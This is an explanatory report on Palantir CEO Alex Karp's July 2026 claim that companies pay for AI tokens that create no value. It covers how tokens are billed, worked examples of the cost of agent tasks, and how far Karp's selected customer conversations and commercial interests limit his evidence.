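# Alex Karp's July 2026 claim that businesses pay for AI tokens that create no value

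## What did Alex Karp say about tokens, and what would make it true?

Alex Karp is a co-founder and the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American software company. Governments, intelligence agencies and businesses use its products to combine very large datasets and make decisions from them, often in military work and surveillance. According to Fair Observer, the company was founded in 2003, and Karp still controls it with two other co-founders, Peter Thiel, its chairman, and Stephen Cohen, its president. Fortune (2026) put its worth at roughly $325 billion in June 2026, and CX Today reported second-quarter revenue of $1.9 billion, up 93 per cent on a year earlier.

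On 1 July 2026 Karp told the business channel CNBC that his corporate customers were "livid" at paying for AI tokens that create no value. He was talking about frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. AI labs charge business customers by the number of tokens that go into a model and come out of it. The charge depends on use, not results, so a draft contract that wins a client costs the same as an equally long summary that nobody opens. Any company that buys AI this way has to work out for itself whether the tokens were worth the money.

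Palantir doesn't train frontier models. It sells what Karp calls the application layer, software that sits between a model and a company's data and work processes. Palantir calls the core of its version the "ontology". Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) pointed out that this makes Palantir both a partner and a competitor of the labs. Karp said on air that he profits from the discontent he was describing.

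### The interview of 1 July

Karp had come on *Squawk Box*, CNBC's morning programme, to talk about a deal with the chip maker Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir would use Nvidia's Nemotron models to build custom AI for US government agencies. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. An agency could train its version on its own data, keep the resulting weights and run the model on its own machines, cut off from outside networks.

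Asked how the deal came about, Karp said that his clients had lost trust in the frontier labs. At first he named no companies and referred only to "Sam and Dario", meaning Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said he was not "throwing shade" at them, but that something had "gone completely wrong". He then described what he called the basic view among American enterprises, which was that they expected to "chillax" and waste their time with tokens. "I'm going to get no value," he said in their voice, "and they're going to get my IP" (intellectual property). When an interviewer said that this did sound like shade, Karp called it "reporting".

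Karp made the remark that drew headlines some minutes later, during a long speech about who should control the models that armies and companies rely on. "At every single enterprise I deal with, these people are livid," he said, and then, speaking as one of them, "I am paying for tokens that create no value." Still speaking as a customer, he accused the labs of stealing the business's weights and its "alpha," a finance term he uses for the know-how that gives a company its edge over competitors. He added that the labs had "irresponsibly oversold" their models. The complaint about value was one of several, and Karp spent more time on control and trust than on price.

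These quotations come from *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the first seven minutes of an interview that lasted nearly twenty. Other reports support the important words. The technology columnist Tim Higgins quotes the "livid" sentence in the same form in *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* confirms its two halves. There are smaller errors. The transcript has "weights in alpha" where Tom's Hardware has "weights and alpha", and PC Gamer's *'Something has gone completely wrong'* changes the "alpha of that business" to "the alphabet business".

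A post on X, which Tom's Hardware reproduced, changed the meaning of Karp's statement by leaving out "I deal with". It gave his "exact words" as "Every single enterprise in this country, these people are LIVID", which refers to American business as a whole rather than Palantir's customers. Karp did invite the wider reading. When the anchor Becky Quick told him that he sounded angry, he replied that she was hearing "the voice of American business that is being channeled through me".

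Reporters also disagreed about what Karp meant when he said the labs were creating a "wealth tax". SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn't hold back in interview* (2026) took it as his name for the high prices that businesses pay. The transcript fits a literal tax better, which makes the phrase poor evidence about token prices. Karp said the tax would not help the poor, and that it would start with the billionaires but everyone at the table would end up paying it. Three weeks earlier, also on CNBC, he had warned that the politics of AI were heading towards Senator Bernie Sanders taking 50 per cent or more.

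Karp gave no figures for what his customers spend on tokens or for what they get back. SmarterX, a consultancy, credits him with an estimate that the labs overcharge threefold, but customers can be overcharged and still gain more from tokens than they spend. Karp instead challenged the others at the table to call a chief executive or two and ask, saying, "They're twice as livid as me."

The dare would test only part of what Karp said. He reported that customers are furious and that they believe the tokens they buy create no value. Calling executives could prove that they are angry without settling whether the belief is true, because people resent bills for many reasons, even when what they bought makes them money. Karp also argued for the belief himself, by asking why anyone with something so valuable to sell would charge for tokens instead of a share of the gains.

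### From tokenmaxxing to sovereignty

Karp's outburst followed at least two months of similar criticism from Palantir. According to SmarterX, Karp's May letter to shareholders 
described Palantir as a sentinel against "the assault of AI slop". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, had been making the same point, saying that "more tokens means more slop."

In early June Karp discussed tokens on TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI had recently bought, during Palantir's AIPCon 10 event. He criticized tokenmaxxing, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Palantir CEO Slams OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Token Economy* defines as treating high token consumption as a stand-in for productivity. Billionaires.Africa (2026) quotes him as saying that people sit there all day, "kind of like a porn addiction". He said some of them were using the models to check the weather. He also described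 their employers' view, which a transcript of the clip, *Alexander Karp on AI token consumption*, gives as "we believe this will create value". In Karp's June account, then, his customers expected AI to create value and objected to the waste, a much milder complaint than the one he attributed to them in July.

He was harsher in *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026 (1080p HD)* (2026), telling Sara Eisen that enterprises were "fed up because this doesn't work". He said executives left meetings with the labs convinced that the labs did not understand their business and only wanted them to use more tokens. Yet in the same conversation he spoke of "very valuable" language models that Palantir's Maven platform makes useful on the battlefield. In a second transcript, *Alex Karp* (2026), he explained that language models are crucial but "the implementation is where the value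 is". He thought a bare model was good enough for work such as investing, where being right 51 per cent of the time is profitable, but not for making a car part or aiming a missile.

On 30 June, the day before the *Squawk Box* interview, Palantir posted nine points on X about what it called AI sovereignty, an institution's control over its own data and models. The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quotes several of them, including "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate". Palantir wrote that tokenmaxxing gives "the addictive feeling of false progress" and rewards throwaway scripts over solid software, and that there is a reason token sellers "refuse to charge based on value". The consultancy Artefact paraphrased Palantir as saying that a company that gives up weights trained on its own experience loses its alpha, or competitive edge,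 to someone else.

*Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a white paper, followed in the week after the interview. Higgins calls it dense and counts 15 steps that businesses and states might take to guard against OpenAI, Anthropic and similar labs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had answered Karp directly when Higgins wrote, on or shortly before 11 July. By then the emphasis had moved from wasted tokens to lost control, and it remained there in Palantir's second-quarter earnings call, where CX Today found sovereignty to be a key theme.

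Within about five weeks, Karp made four claims that each need different evidence: companies waste tokens, the labs' products do not work for serious enterprises, tokens create no value, and whatever customers gain may be offset by the know-how they lose.

### What "no value" can mean

Karp's claim is unclear partly because an angry customer might say tokens create "no value" either when they produce nothing or when they produce less than they cost. Businesses usually judge a purchase by its return on investment (ROI), which is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. If $100 of tokens brings in nothing, the ROI is minus 100 per cent. If the tokens save $60 of someone's time, they have created value, but the buyer has still lost money and the ROI is minus 40 per cent. For a business, the useful question is whether the tokens bring in more than they cost.

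Karp's claim is also ambiguous about which tokens create no value. A hypothetical company spends $100,000 a year on tokens for work that suits the model well, such as answering routine customer letters, and saves $300,000 in other costs. It then doubles the budget, but staff use the extra tokens to run the same query five times and generate reports that nobody reads, so the second $100,000 saves nothing.

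| | Cost of tokens | Saving | Net gain | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | 200% |
| Second $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | −$100,000 | −100% |
| Whole budget | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

The tokens are worth $300,000 in total, an average of $1.50 for every dollar spent. Their marginal value, which is what one more dollar of tokens adds, is zero once the company has spent its first $100,000. The budget as a whole returns more than it costs, but half of it is wasted. A finance director who looks at the bottom row would renew the contract, while a department head who sees only where the latest money went could tell Karp that the company is paying for tokens that create no value. Both would be right, and the company would do best to halve its budget, which would raise its net gain from $100,000 to $200,000.

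With that in hand, Karp's sentence comes apart into five claims.

**No tokens create value.** This is the literal reading of Karp's claim. One well-documented buyer whose tokens saved or earned anything would refute it, and no realistic amount of evidence could confirm it. Karp does not believe it himself, since Palantir's products run on language models, and Axios noted that in the same interview he called Amodei a "historic figure" and marvelled at Anthropic's growth.

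**The average business buyer gains nothing.** On this reading, the claim is true if business buyers' combined gains are no greater than what they paid. One success story wouldn't refute it, because other buyers' losses may outweigh that gain. The best test would compare similar companies with and without the tools, ideally assigned at random, and track costs and profits long enough to catch delayed gains. A clearly positive average net gain in a representative sample would refute the claim. Executives' own estimates are weaker evidence either way, because a manager who championed the purchase has reason to see a return, and one who has just seen the bill may underestimate it.

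**Many buyers gain nothing.** This can be true even when the average buyer comes out ahead. Suppose that ten companies each spend $200,000 on tokens, that nine of them get nothing back and that the tenth saves $3 million. Together they have spent $2 million and saved $3 million, so the average buyer is $100,000 ahead. This claim depends instead on the share of buyers with no return. "Many" has no fixed threshold, but a third would surely qualify and one in fifty would not. A company that has found no gain may not have looked for one, so a survey has to distinguish companies that measured their return and found none from companies that never measured it.

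**The last tokens bought add nothing.** The invented company is in this situation, which is also the closest match to what Karp said on TBPN in June. A company can test for it by cutting its token budget, or capping each employee's use, and checking whether the work suffers. Figures for total spending and total returns can't settle the question, as the table shows. If output and quality hold steady, the tokens the company gave up were adding nothing. If it loses more than it saves, the claim is false for that company. Some businesses have begun to run this test unintentionally. Quartz (2026) reported that Uber and Microsoft were among those that capped or restricted employees' access to expensive AI coding tools after going over budget.

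**Lost know-how cancels the gains.** Karp said the true cost is "what you make minus what you lose", where the loss is the value of the business itself. If the invented company's use of a lab's model also gave competitors know-how worth $100,000, its net gain would fall to zero. This is the only one of the five claims that could hold even if every token a company bought did exactly what the lab had promised. To confirm it, someone would have to show that know-how passed from customers to a lab or to rivals through the use of the models, and that the customers lost at least as much business as they gained. Proof that no know-how passes, or that the losses are small compared with the gains, would refute it. Such proof is hard to get, because a company may lose its edge years after it sent the data, and for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

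## How are tokens billed, and why do bills rise while prices fall?

AI labs price tokens by the million. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of about three-quarters of an English word per token, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, close to the length of the Bible. A short question and answer usually cost less than a cent, but bills grow large when software repeatedly sends a model a lot of text.

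### What the customer pays for

Sellers charge separately for input and output. Input is everything sent to the model with a request, including the question, any standing instructions, attached documents and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model writes. Output costs five times as much per token as input on all five models in the table below. Kimi (2026), which sells the open-weight model Kimi K3, attributes the difference to the extra computation needed to generate output. A model can process the tokens in a prompt in parallel, but it has to produce its answer one token at a time.

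Output also includes the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, which the seller may hide or only summarise. Apidog, a maker of software tools, lists this reasoning under output in its pricing guide for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At $20 per million output tokens, a visible answer of 500 tokens costs one cent. If the model first writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning, the same answer costs ten cents.

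Repeated input is much cheaper than new input. If a customer keeps sending the same long document, the seller can cache the processed version and reuse it, which saves most of the work. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text for five minutes, or twice the rate for an hour. Reading it back costs 10 per cent of the normal rate on most of its models and 5 per cent on Claude Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most everyday work. A single reading saves more than the extra charge for five-minute storage.

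Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic halves both rates for batch work, where a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. OpenAI takes 30 per cent off eligible background requests if it has two hours to finish them, and 40 per cent if it has eight. OpenAI's fastest service for its newest models costs three times the standard rate, and this will rise to six times in March 2027. Both companies also charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the results.

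The table gives standard list prices from the sellers' pages in October and November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the rates for the company's most capable generally available model, which came out on 9 November at a price 20 per cent below its predecessor's.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
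| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |

Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, costs 50% more per token than GPT-6.2 Sol, though others are cheaper. For example, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, hosts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Large customers may pay less than the list price, since Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case.

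### What one agent task costs

OpenAI describes the calculation in its help pages: multiply each kind of token by its rate and add up the results.

Cost = (fresh input × input rate) + (cached input × cached rate) + (output × output rate)

The formula matters most for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools and calling a model repeatedly. The model retains nothing between calls, so at each step the agent's software has to send it the instructions, the files and the record of what has happened so far.

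For example, an agent might need 40 calls to fix a bug. If each call sends 60,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the job uses 2.4 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. At Opus 5.5's rates of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, without caching, the input costs $9.60 and the output $0.80, for a total of $10.40. Input accounts for more than 90% of the cost, and most of it repeats text sent in earlier calls.

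If 90 per cent of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the cached part costs $0.86, the fresh input $0.96 and the output still $0.80, so the total falls to about $2.62. Opus 5.5's cached rate is a twentieth of the input price, which lowers the total to $2.19. Storing all the fresh input in the cache for five minutes adds $0.24, for a final bill of about $2.43.

The same token counts on Fable 5.2 would cost $20.80 without caching and $3.95 with it, before storage charges. On GPT-6.2 Sol they would cost $5.20 and $1.10. These comparisons are rough because each developer's models split text into tokens differently and one model may need fewer steps than another.

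An agent is worth its fee if the labour it saves would have cost at least as much. If an hour of a programmer's time costs the company $100, the agent must save about six minutes to cover its $10.40 cost. With caching, a minute and a half is enough. The time required is so short that tokens can probably pay for themselves, at least sometimes, on tasks the agent does well.

In practice, the agent has to save more time than that, because somebody usually has to check its work. If a programmer spends fifteen minutes checking, that costs $25, more than double the uncached bill, and the agent would have to save about 21 minutes before the company gained anything. Failed attempts add to the cost too. Upcurious' *How Agentic Work Broke Token Pricing*, a newsletter article, recommends judging AI by the cost per successful task, which includes retries and divides by the success rate. If only half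 of the runs produce something usable, each usable result costs $20.80 in tokens without caching, and people also lose the time they spend checking the failures.

The invoice doesn't show whether a run succeeded or failed, since the rates are the same either way. Turning on caching would cut the cost of this task by about three-quarters while the agent did the same work. The bill depends on how much computation the customer used and at what rates, so a large bill isn't evidence of either value or waste.

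### From flat fees to meters

Many people never see a token price because they pay a monthly subscription. The seller promises access up to some limit and bears the risk that a heavy user will cost more to serve than the fee covers. Anthropic's individual plans have weekly limits, and most also have limits for each five-hour period. How quickly a subscriber reaches these limits depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the size of any files.

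Agents have strained this arrangement. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, argues that the labs priced their flat plans for chat, but customers then used them for heavy, automated programming work. It cites a Microsoft Research finding that agentic coding uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard query. Anthropic and Kimi both still sell subscriptions, so Arize goes too far when it concludes that agents have "dismantled" the subscription model. But the most expensive use is increasingly billed by usage. Subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan can use Fable only by buying usage credits, while those on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly limits on it.

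The change has gone further for large businesses. Anthropic lists its Enterprise plan at a price per seat plus its ordinary token rates, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, gives the self-serve seat price as $20 a month. The seat is the smaller part of the bill, since two uncached runs of the programming task above would cost more than the monthly fee. OpenAI also now publishes token rates for models used in ChatGPT.

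Metering makes a company more aware of how much its employees use AI models. Under a flat fee, an employee can ask a model the same question five times at no extra cost to the employer, until they reach a usage limit. When use is metered, each repeat adds to the bill, and the finance department has to explain the monthly total. Some of the anger Karp described could come from the switch to metering alone, even if employees were getting as much use out of the models as before.

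### The price of the same work

AI has become much cheaper for the same standard of work. In a 2025 review of its work, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, said the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI has estimated the fall at anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Those figures probably overstate how fast buyers' costs are falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the older data don't account for the extra tokens reasoning models use, and that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Its lower, very rough estimate is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year.

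One of its examples shows how misleading a price list can be. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December GPT-5.2 matched the score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive, but the total cost fell by a factor of about three because the model used fewer than an eighth as many tokens.

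The reverse happened this November. Fable 5.2's token prices are 20 per cent lower than Fable 5.1's, yet a task at the model's maximum effort setting cost roughly twice as much in independent testing, according to CloudZero, which sells software for controlling cloud costs. If both figures are right and the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same, the newer model used about two and a half times as many tokens per task. The doubling applies only to the highest setting, and customers can choose a lower one.

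In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by pricing whole tests. They recorded how many tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming, then multiplied these counts by the lowest prices available at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that gave the best results for the money, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Across all models, it fell almost half as fast. They attribute about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition.

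Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On the science test, about half of the progress in scores came with higher spending per run, so a buyer who held spending constant would have seen models improve about half as fast.

Suppose two companies each spend $100,000 a year on tokens and follow these trends exactly. A year later, the company that accepts last year's quality pays between $10,000 and $20,000 for the same work, while the company that insists on the best model available pays between $300,000 and $1.8 million. The first could truthfully say that prices fell sharply, and the second that costs rose sharply, even though they buy in the same market. Real budgets won't swing this much, because office work differs from exam questions and few companies use the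 top model for everything.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a similar split in the price per token. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for economy models and about every year and a half for mid-range models. Flagship models showed almost no steady downward trend, because those with reasoning cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as those without it.

### Where the extra tokens come from

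A company's spending on tokens is the price per token times the number of tokens per task times the number of tasks. If the price halves while each task uses ten times as many tokens, the company pays five times as much for the same number of tasks.

Agents account for much of the growth in tokens per task. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a typical range of 20 to 100 turns per task. Long tasks are disproportionately expensive because each step adds to the record that the agent sends with the next. If the first call sends *a* tokens and each later call sends *g* more than the last, then *n* calls send *n* × *a* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls.

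The programming task above fits this pattern if the first call sends 21,000 tokens and each later call sends 2,000 more than the one before. Over 40 calls, that averages 60,000 tokens a call, or 2.4 million in total. If the agent gets stuck and needs 80 calls, the total rises to 8 million, and the uncached cost at Opus 5.5's rates more than triples, from $10.40 to $33.60.

Caching avoids most of this cost. Only 99,000 of the 2.4 million tokens in the shorter run are new, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that real agents also reuse their opening text to an extremely high degree. If every repeated token came from the cache, the two runs would cost about $1.76 and $4.06, including storage. This requires the agent's software to use the cache properly and each call to arrive before the stored text expires. Long runs became cheaper still in September, when Anthropic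 cut the charge for rereading text by 75 per cent with the release of Fable 5.1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

Reasoning adds tokens, which are billed at the higher output rate. Arize reports that frontier models write more than 100,000 output tokens for a single task on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work. At Fable 5.2's price, the output alone costs at least $4 per task. The FrontierMath example shows that reasoning doesn't have to keep getting longer, but buyers who choose the highest effort settings pay for more of it.

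Newer models can also cost more to use, sometimes without a change in the list price. According to Upcurious, OpenAI doubled its rates between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, to $5 for input and $30 for output. Anthropic kept the price of Claude Opus 4.7 the same but changed how the model divides text into tokens. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* cites Anthropic as saying that models from 4.7 onwards turn the same text into roughly 30 per cent more tokens, so the same input document costs about 30 per cent more at the same rate. The usual estimate of 750,000 words per million tokens is therefore too high for these models, and IntuitionLabs puts the figure at about 555,000.

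List prices have since fallen. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, down from $15 for Opus 4.1, which is a large cut even though Opus 5.5 uses 30 per cent more tokens per page. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than GPT-5.5 was. In late 2026, an upgrade is most likely to raise a company's rates when the company moves up a tier. Moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, for instance, doubles the price of both fresh input and output.

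The remaining factor is the number of tasks. Fortune (2026) explains rising AI bills by the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using for more things. Cheaper tokens might likewise make it worthwhile to have a model check every invoice instead of a sample. But total spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. After a 75 per cent price cut, customers would have to use more than four times as many tokens.

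Use is growing that fast in some places. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. In November it estimated that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as the raw computing power behind it.

It is harder to say how much of this growth comes from lower prices. Agents have become far more capable over the same period, and people would probably have used them more even if prices hadn't fallen. OpenAI's researchers work for the seller, so cuts to public prices are unlikely to explain why they use more. Fortune's report also describes Meta and Amazon encouraging staff to use AI, with tokenmaxxing as one result. Employees who use more tokens to please a manager aren't responding to lower prices.

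The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI's spending shows how intensively its researchers use agents, not what they get for each dollar. The same is true of any customer's bill, which might triple because agents have taken over useful work, because one agent was stuck in a loop all month, or because somebody switched to a more expensive model.

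## How far can Karp speak for dissatisfied customers?

Karp's evidence on 1 July was what customers had told him. The strength of that evidence depends on which customers he hears from and what he gains by repeating their complaints.

### What Karp is in a position to hear

Karp has better access to large buyers of AI than most people who comment on it. MarketBeat reports that Palantir had 954 customers at the end of 2025. According to the machine-made transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the 20 largest paid an average of $146 million each over the latest twelve months, or about $2.9 billion in total, which is roughly two-fifths of Palantir's revenue for the period. Executives at companies that spend this much can presumably speak to Karp directly, and they may well tell him what they think of their other suppliers.

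The customers are also varied. Those that Palantir's managers mentioned on the call included a defence contractor, a construction company, a hospital and a maker of home appliances. If all of them had the same complaint about tokens, the cause would be unlikely to be specific to one industry.

Karp says the public hears so little of this anger because many enterprises "don't want to speak in public" and leave it to him, according to PC Gamer. That is plausible, since a chief executive who complains about wasted tokens admits to having approved the spending, and may still need the lab's models. But nobody outside those private conversations can check how many customers complained, or whether they said "no value" or something milder that Karp put more strongly on television.

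Karp admitted on air that he profits from customers' discontent. That counts in his favour, but it is no guide to how much to discount what he said.

### Who becomes a Palantir customer

Companies that are happy with a model on its own have little reason to pay Palantir for software to put around it. Companies that have tried a model and been disappointed have much more reason to, so they are probably overrepresented among Karp's customers.

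This selection effect can be large. In a hypothetical market of 10,000 companies, 2,000 are unhappy with what they get from a model alone. If a fifth of the unhappy companies hire Palantir, but only one in fifty of the others do, Palantir gets 400 customers who were unhappy with a model alone and 160 who were content. The unhappy companies would make up 71 per cent of Palantir's customers but only 20 per cent of the market, so Karp could report every conversation accurately and still greatly overstate dissatisfaction among American businesses.

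The real numbers are unknown, but many of Palantir's customers were recently shopping for AI software. MarketBeat puts customer growth during 2025 at 34 per cent, so at least a quarter of the 954 customers had joined within the year. Karp's conversations are also a selected sample, because an executive who meets him to discuss moving away from a lab's models will naturally talk about what is wrong with them.

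Karp didn't say how many customers he had asked, what he had asked them or whether anyone had disagreed, so his phrase "every single enterprise I deal with" is not a count of dissatisfied customers.

It is also unclear which tokens Karp's customers meant. Karp's theory is that tokens become valuable once they run through an application layer, and his customers have bought one from him. If they are still livid, they must be complaining mainly about tokens they buy directly from the labs, or about their experience before they hired Palantir. Otherwise the complaint would count against Palantir too. So Karp is largely giving a second-hand account of purchases that his company doesn't manage.

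The closest example of a named dissatisfied customer came four months later, on Palantir's November earnings call. Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, said that the defence contractor L3Harris had trained open models on its own data and, in less than 48 hours, had one that outperformed the frontier model it had been using. Preliminary results put the cost saving at 95 per cent. If that figure holds up, L3Harris had been paying about twenty times what it needed to for that job and would have reason to be dissatisfied. But that doesn't mean the frontier model's work was worthless, and a company is unlikely to look for a cheaper way to do worthless work. Palantir also chose which customers to quote, and it was unlikely to mention failed projects in a sales presentation.

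### What Palantir gains from the complaint

Karp recommends models that the customer controls, a remedy Palantir sells through its partnership with Nvidia. The more buyers distrust the frontier labs, the more attractive that offer becomes.

Karp may also have been protecting Palantir's business. *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who listed Anthropic's products for science, security, law and coding. Sacks argued that the company watches where others create value with its models and then enters those markets. He is a longtime critic of Anthropic, but the products are real, and Palantir builds on Anthropic's models. Vellante (2026), in *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI*, likewise describes the dispute as a contest over who will control the layer that holds a company's own knowledge.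 If he is right, the labs are competing for the most valuable part of Palantir's business.

Palantir's shares closed at $125.62 on the day of the interview, up 7.7 per cent. It is doubtful that Karp moved the stock by 8 per cent "with a single television appearance", as Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO has a blunt verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic* claims. StockStory's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026), published just after the market closed, didn't mention the interview. It attributed the rise to the Nvidia partnership, new business with the US Army and the airline company Surf Air Mobility, and a disclosure that President Trump owned at least $1 million of the shares. An analyst had also upgraded two other software companies that day.

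Even the Nvidia explanation is incomplete, because the deal was already two days old. Bolsamania's *Palantir celebra en Wall Street su alianza con Nvidia* (2026) reported that Palantir's shares rose 2.45 per cent on 29 June, when the companies announced it. With so much happening at once, the share price is weak evidence of whether investors believed Karp.

Palantir's sales are better evidence of what customers want. *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the results for July to September, the first full quarter after the interview.

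| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $2.3 billion | +96% |
| Revenue from US businesses | $984 million | +148% |
| Revenue from US government | $953 million | +96% |
| Total contract value | $2.9 billion | +6% |
| US commercial contract value | $1.5 billion | +11% |

Palantir's revenue grew faster than at any time since it went public, and for the first time US businesses paid it more than the US government did. Companies plainly think the application layer is worth buying. That fits Karp's account of disappointed customers looking for something better, but it fits equally well if customers like the labs' models and want to do more with them.

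There is also little sign that customers rushed to Palantir after July. Revenue from US businesses had already grown 149 per cent in the quarter before. Contract value should respond sooner than revenue when new customers arrive, but it rose far more slowly. This is weak evidence, because a few very large deals can distort contract value in any one quarter.

### Palantir runs on the labs' tokens

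Palantir's customers use the models that Karp complained about. Palantir's *Supported LLMs* lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7, along with open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Customers can use them in AIP, the company's platform for applying language models to their data.

Palantir kept adding AI models after the interview. Its *Announcements* (2026) list Claude Sonnet 5 on 7 July, the GPT-5.6 series on 14 July and Claude Opus 5 on 30 July. By 13 July someone on Palantir's developer forum had asked when GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 would be available. One forum question proves little about 954 customers, but a company doesn't usually keep adding products that every customer resents.

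Some of those customers have used the labs' models for serious work. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that by March, Anthropic had served the US government through Palantir for more than a year. Palantir's customers used Anthropic's models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data and make decisions from them. This use is not a measured return, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that tokens create no value for anyone Karp deals with.

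Palantir also meters tokens. Its *Compute usage with AIP Analyst* explains the charges for an agent that answers questions about a company's data. Palantir counts the model's input and output tokens and converts them into "compute-seconds", its unit of use, at a rate that depends on the model. Searching the customer's data uses further compute. Customers with enterprise contracts may have different terms, but Palantir's standard method is to charge for use, as the labs do. Karp's question about why the labs charge for tokens therefore applies to his own company too.

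The same guide shows that an application layer doesn't eliminate waste. Palantir warns that a single question can trigger many model calls, and that each question costs more as an analysis goes on. An agent exploring unfamiliar data also runs more searches whose results it discards. Palantir advises customers to move repeated calculations out of the agent and into an ordinary program, which is cheaper and more reliable.

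Karp's argument is strongest on routine calculation. If software does the calculation and the model receives only the result, the customer buys fewer tokens for the same answer. Palantir sells a product that does this, and its documentation plausibly explains why leaving a model to work everything out for itself can be expensive. On 2 July, the day after the interview, Palantir also began letting administrators set their own limits on how much each employee could use the models.

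Karp's more careful statements are consistent with what Palantir sells. Constellation Research's *Palantir delivers strong Q4, sees 2026 US commercial revenue surge ahead* quotes his letter to shareholders: "The large language models alone will not lead us to salvation." On *Squawk Box* itself, he argued that value comes from combining a model with an application layer and computing power. This implies that customers who buy tokens without the rest may well be disappointed, which is a much weaker claim than that tokens create no value. The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it is also Palantir's sales pitch.

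### Who else has complained, and how the labs replied

Karp got support from one of his targets, Sam Altman, who told CNBC that companies' concern about the cost of AI was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported. Altman's company sells tokens, so he had reason to play the problem down, but the remark wasn't entirely against his interest. He made it hours after Anthropic had filed paperwork to go public, and Axios said a corporate backlash could hurt Anthropic more than other labs because it relies heavily on business customers.

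Altman conceded that cost was a fair concern, but not that customers get nothing. Most of the other complaints on record are also about price. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spend on Claude, which is useful testimony because the investor stands to lose if they cut back. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, said that some open models were as good "without the price tag". Mark Zuckerberg called some other labs' pricing "very extreme", but he was launching a paid Meta model at the time and hoped to undercut them.

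A survey can avoid the selection problem by including companies that never hired Palantir. Axios cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after the companies invested in AI. Forty per cent reported cost savings of less than 10 per cent. This is broader evidence than Karp's conversations, but a company that saved 8 per cent may still have saved enough to cover its AI bill. Savings also don't measure anger, so testing whether customers are livid would require asking a representative group of buyers how satisfied they are with each model supplier and whether they would buy from it again.

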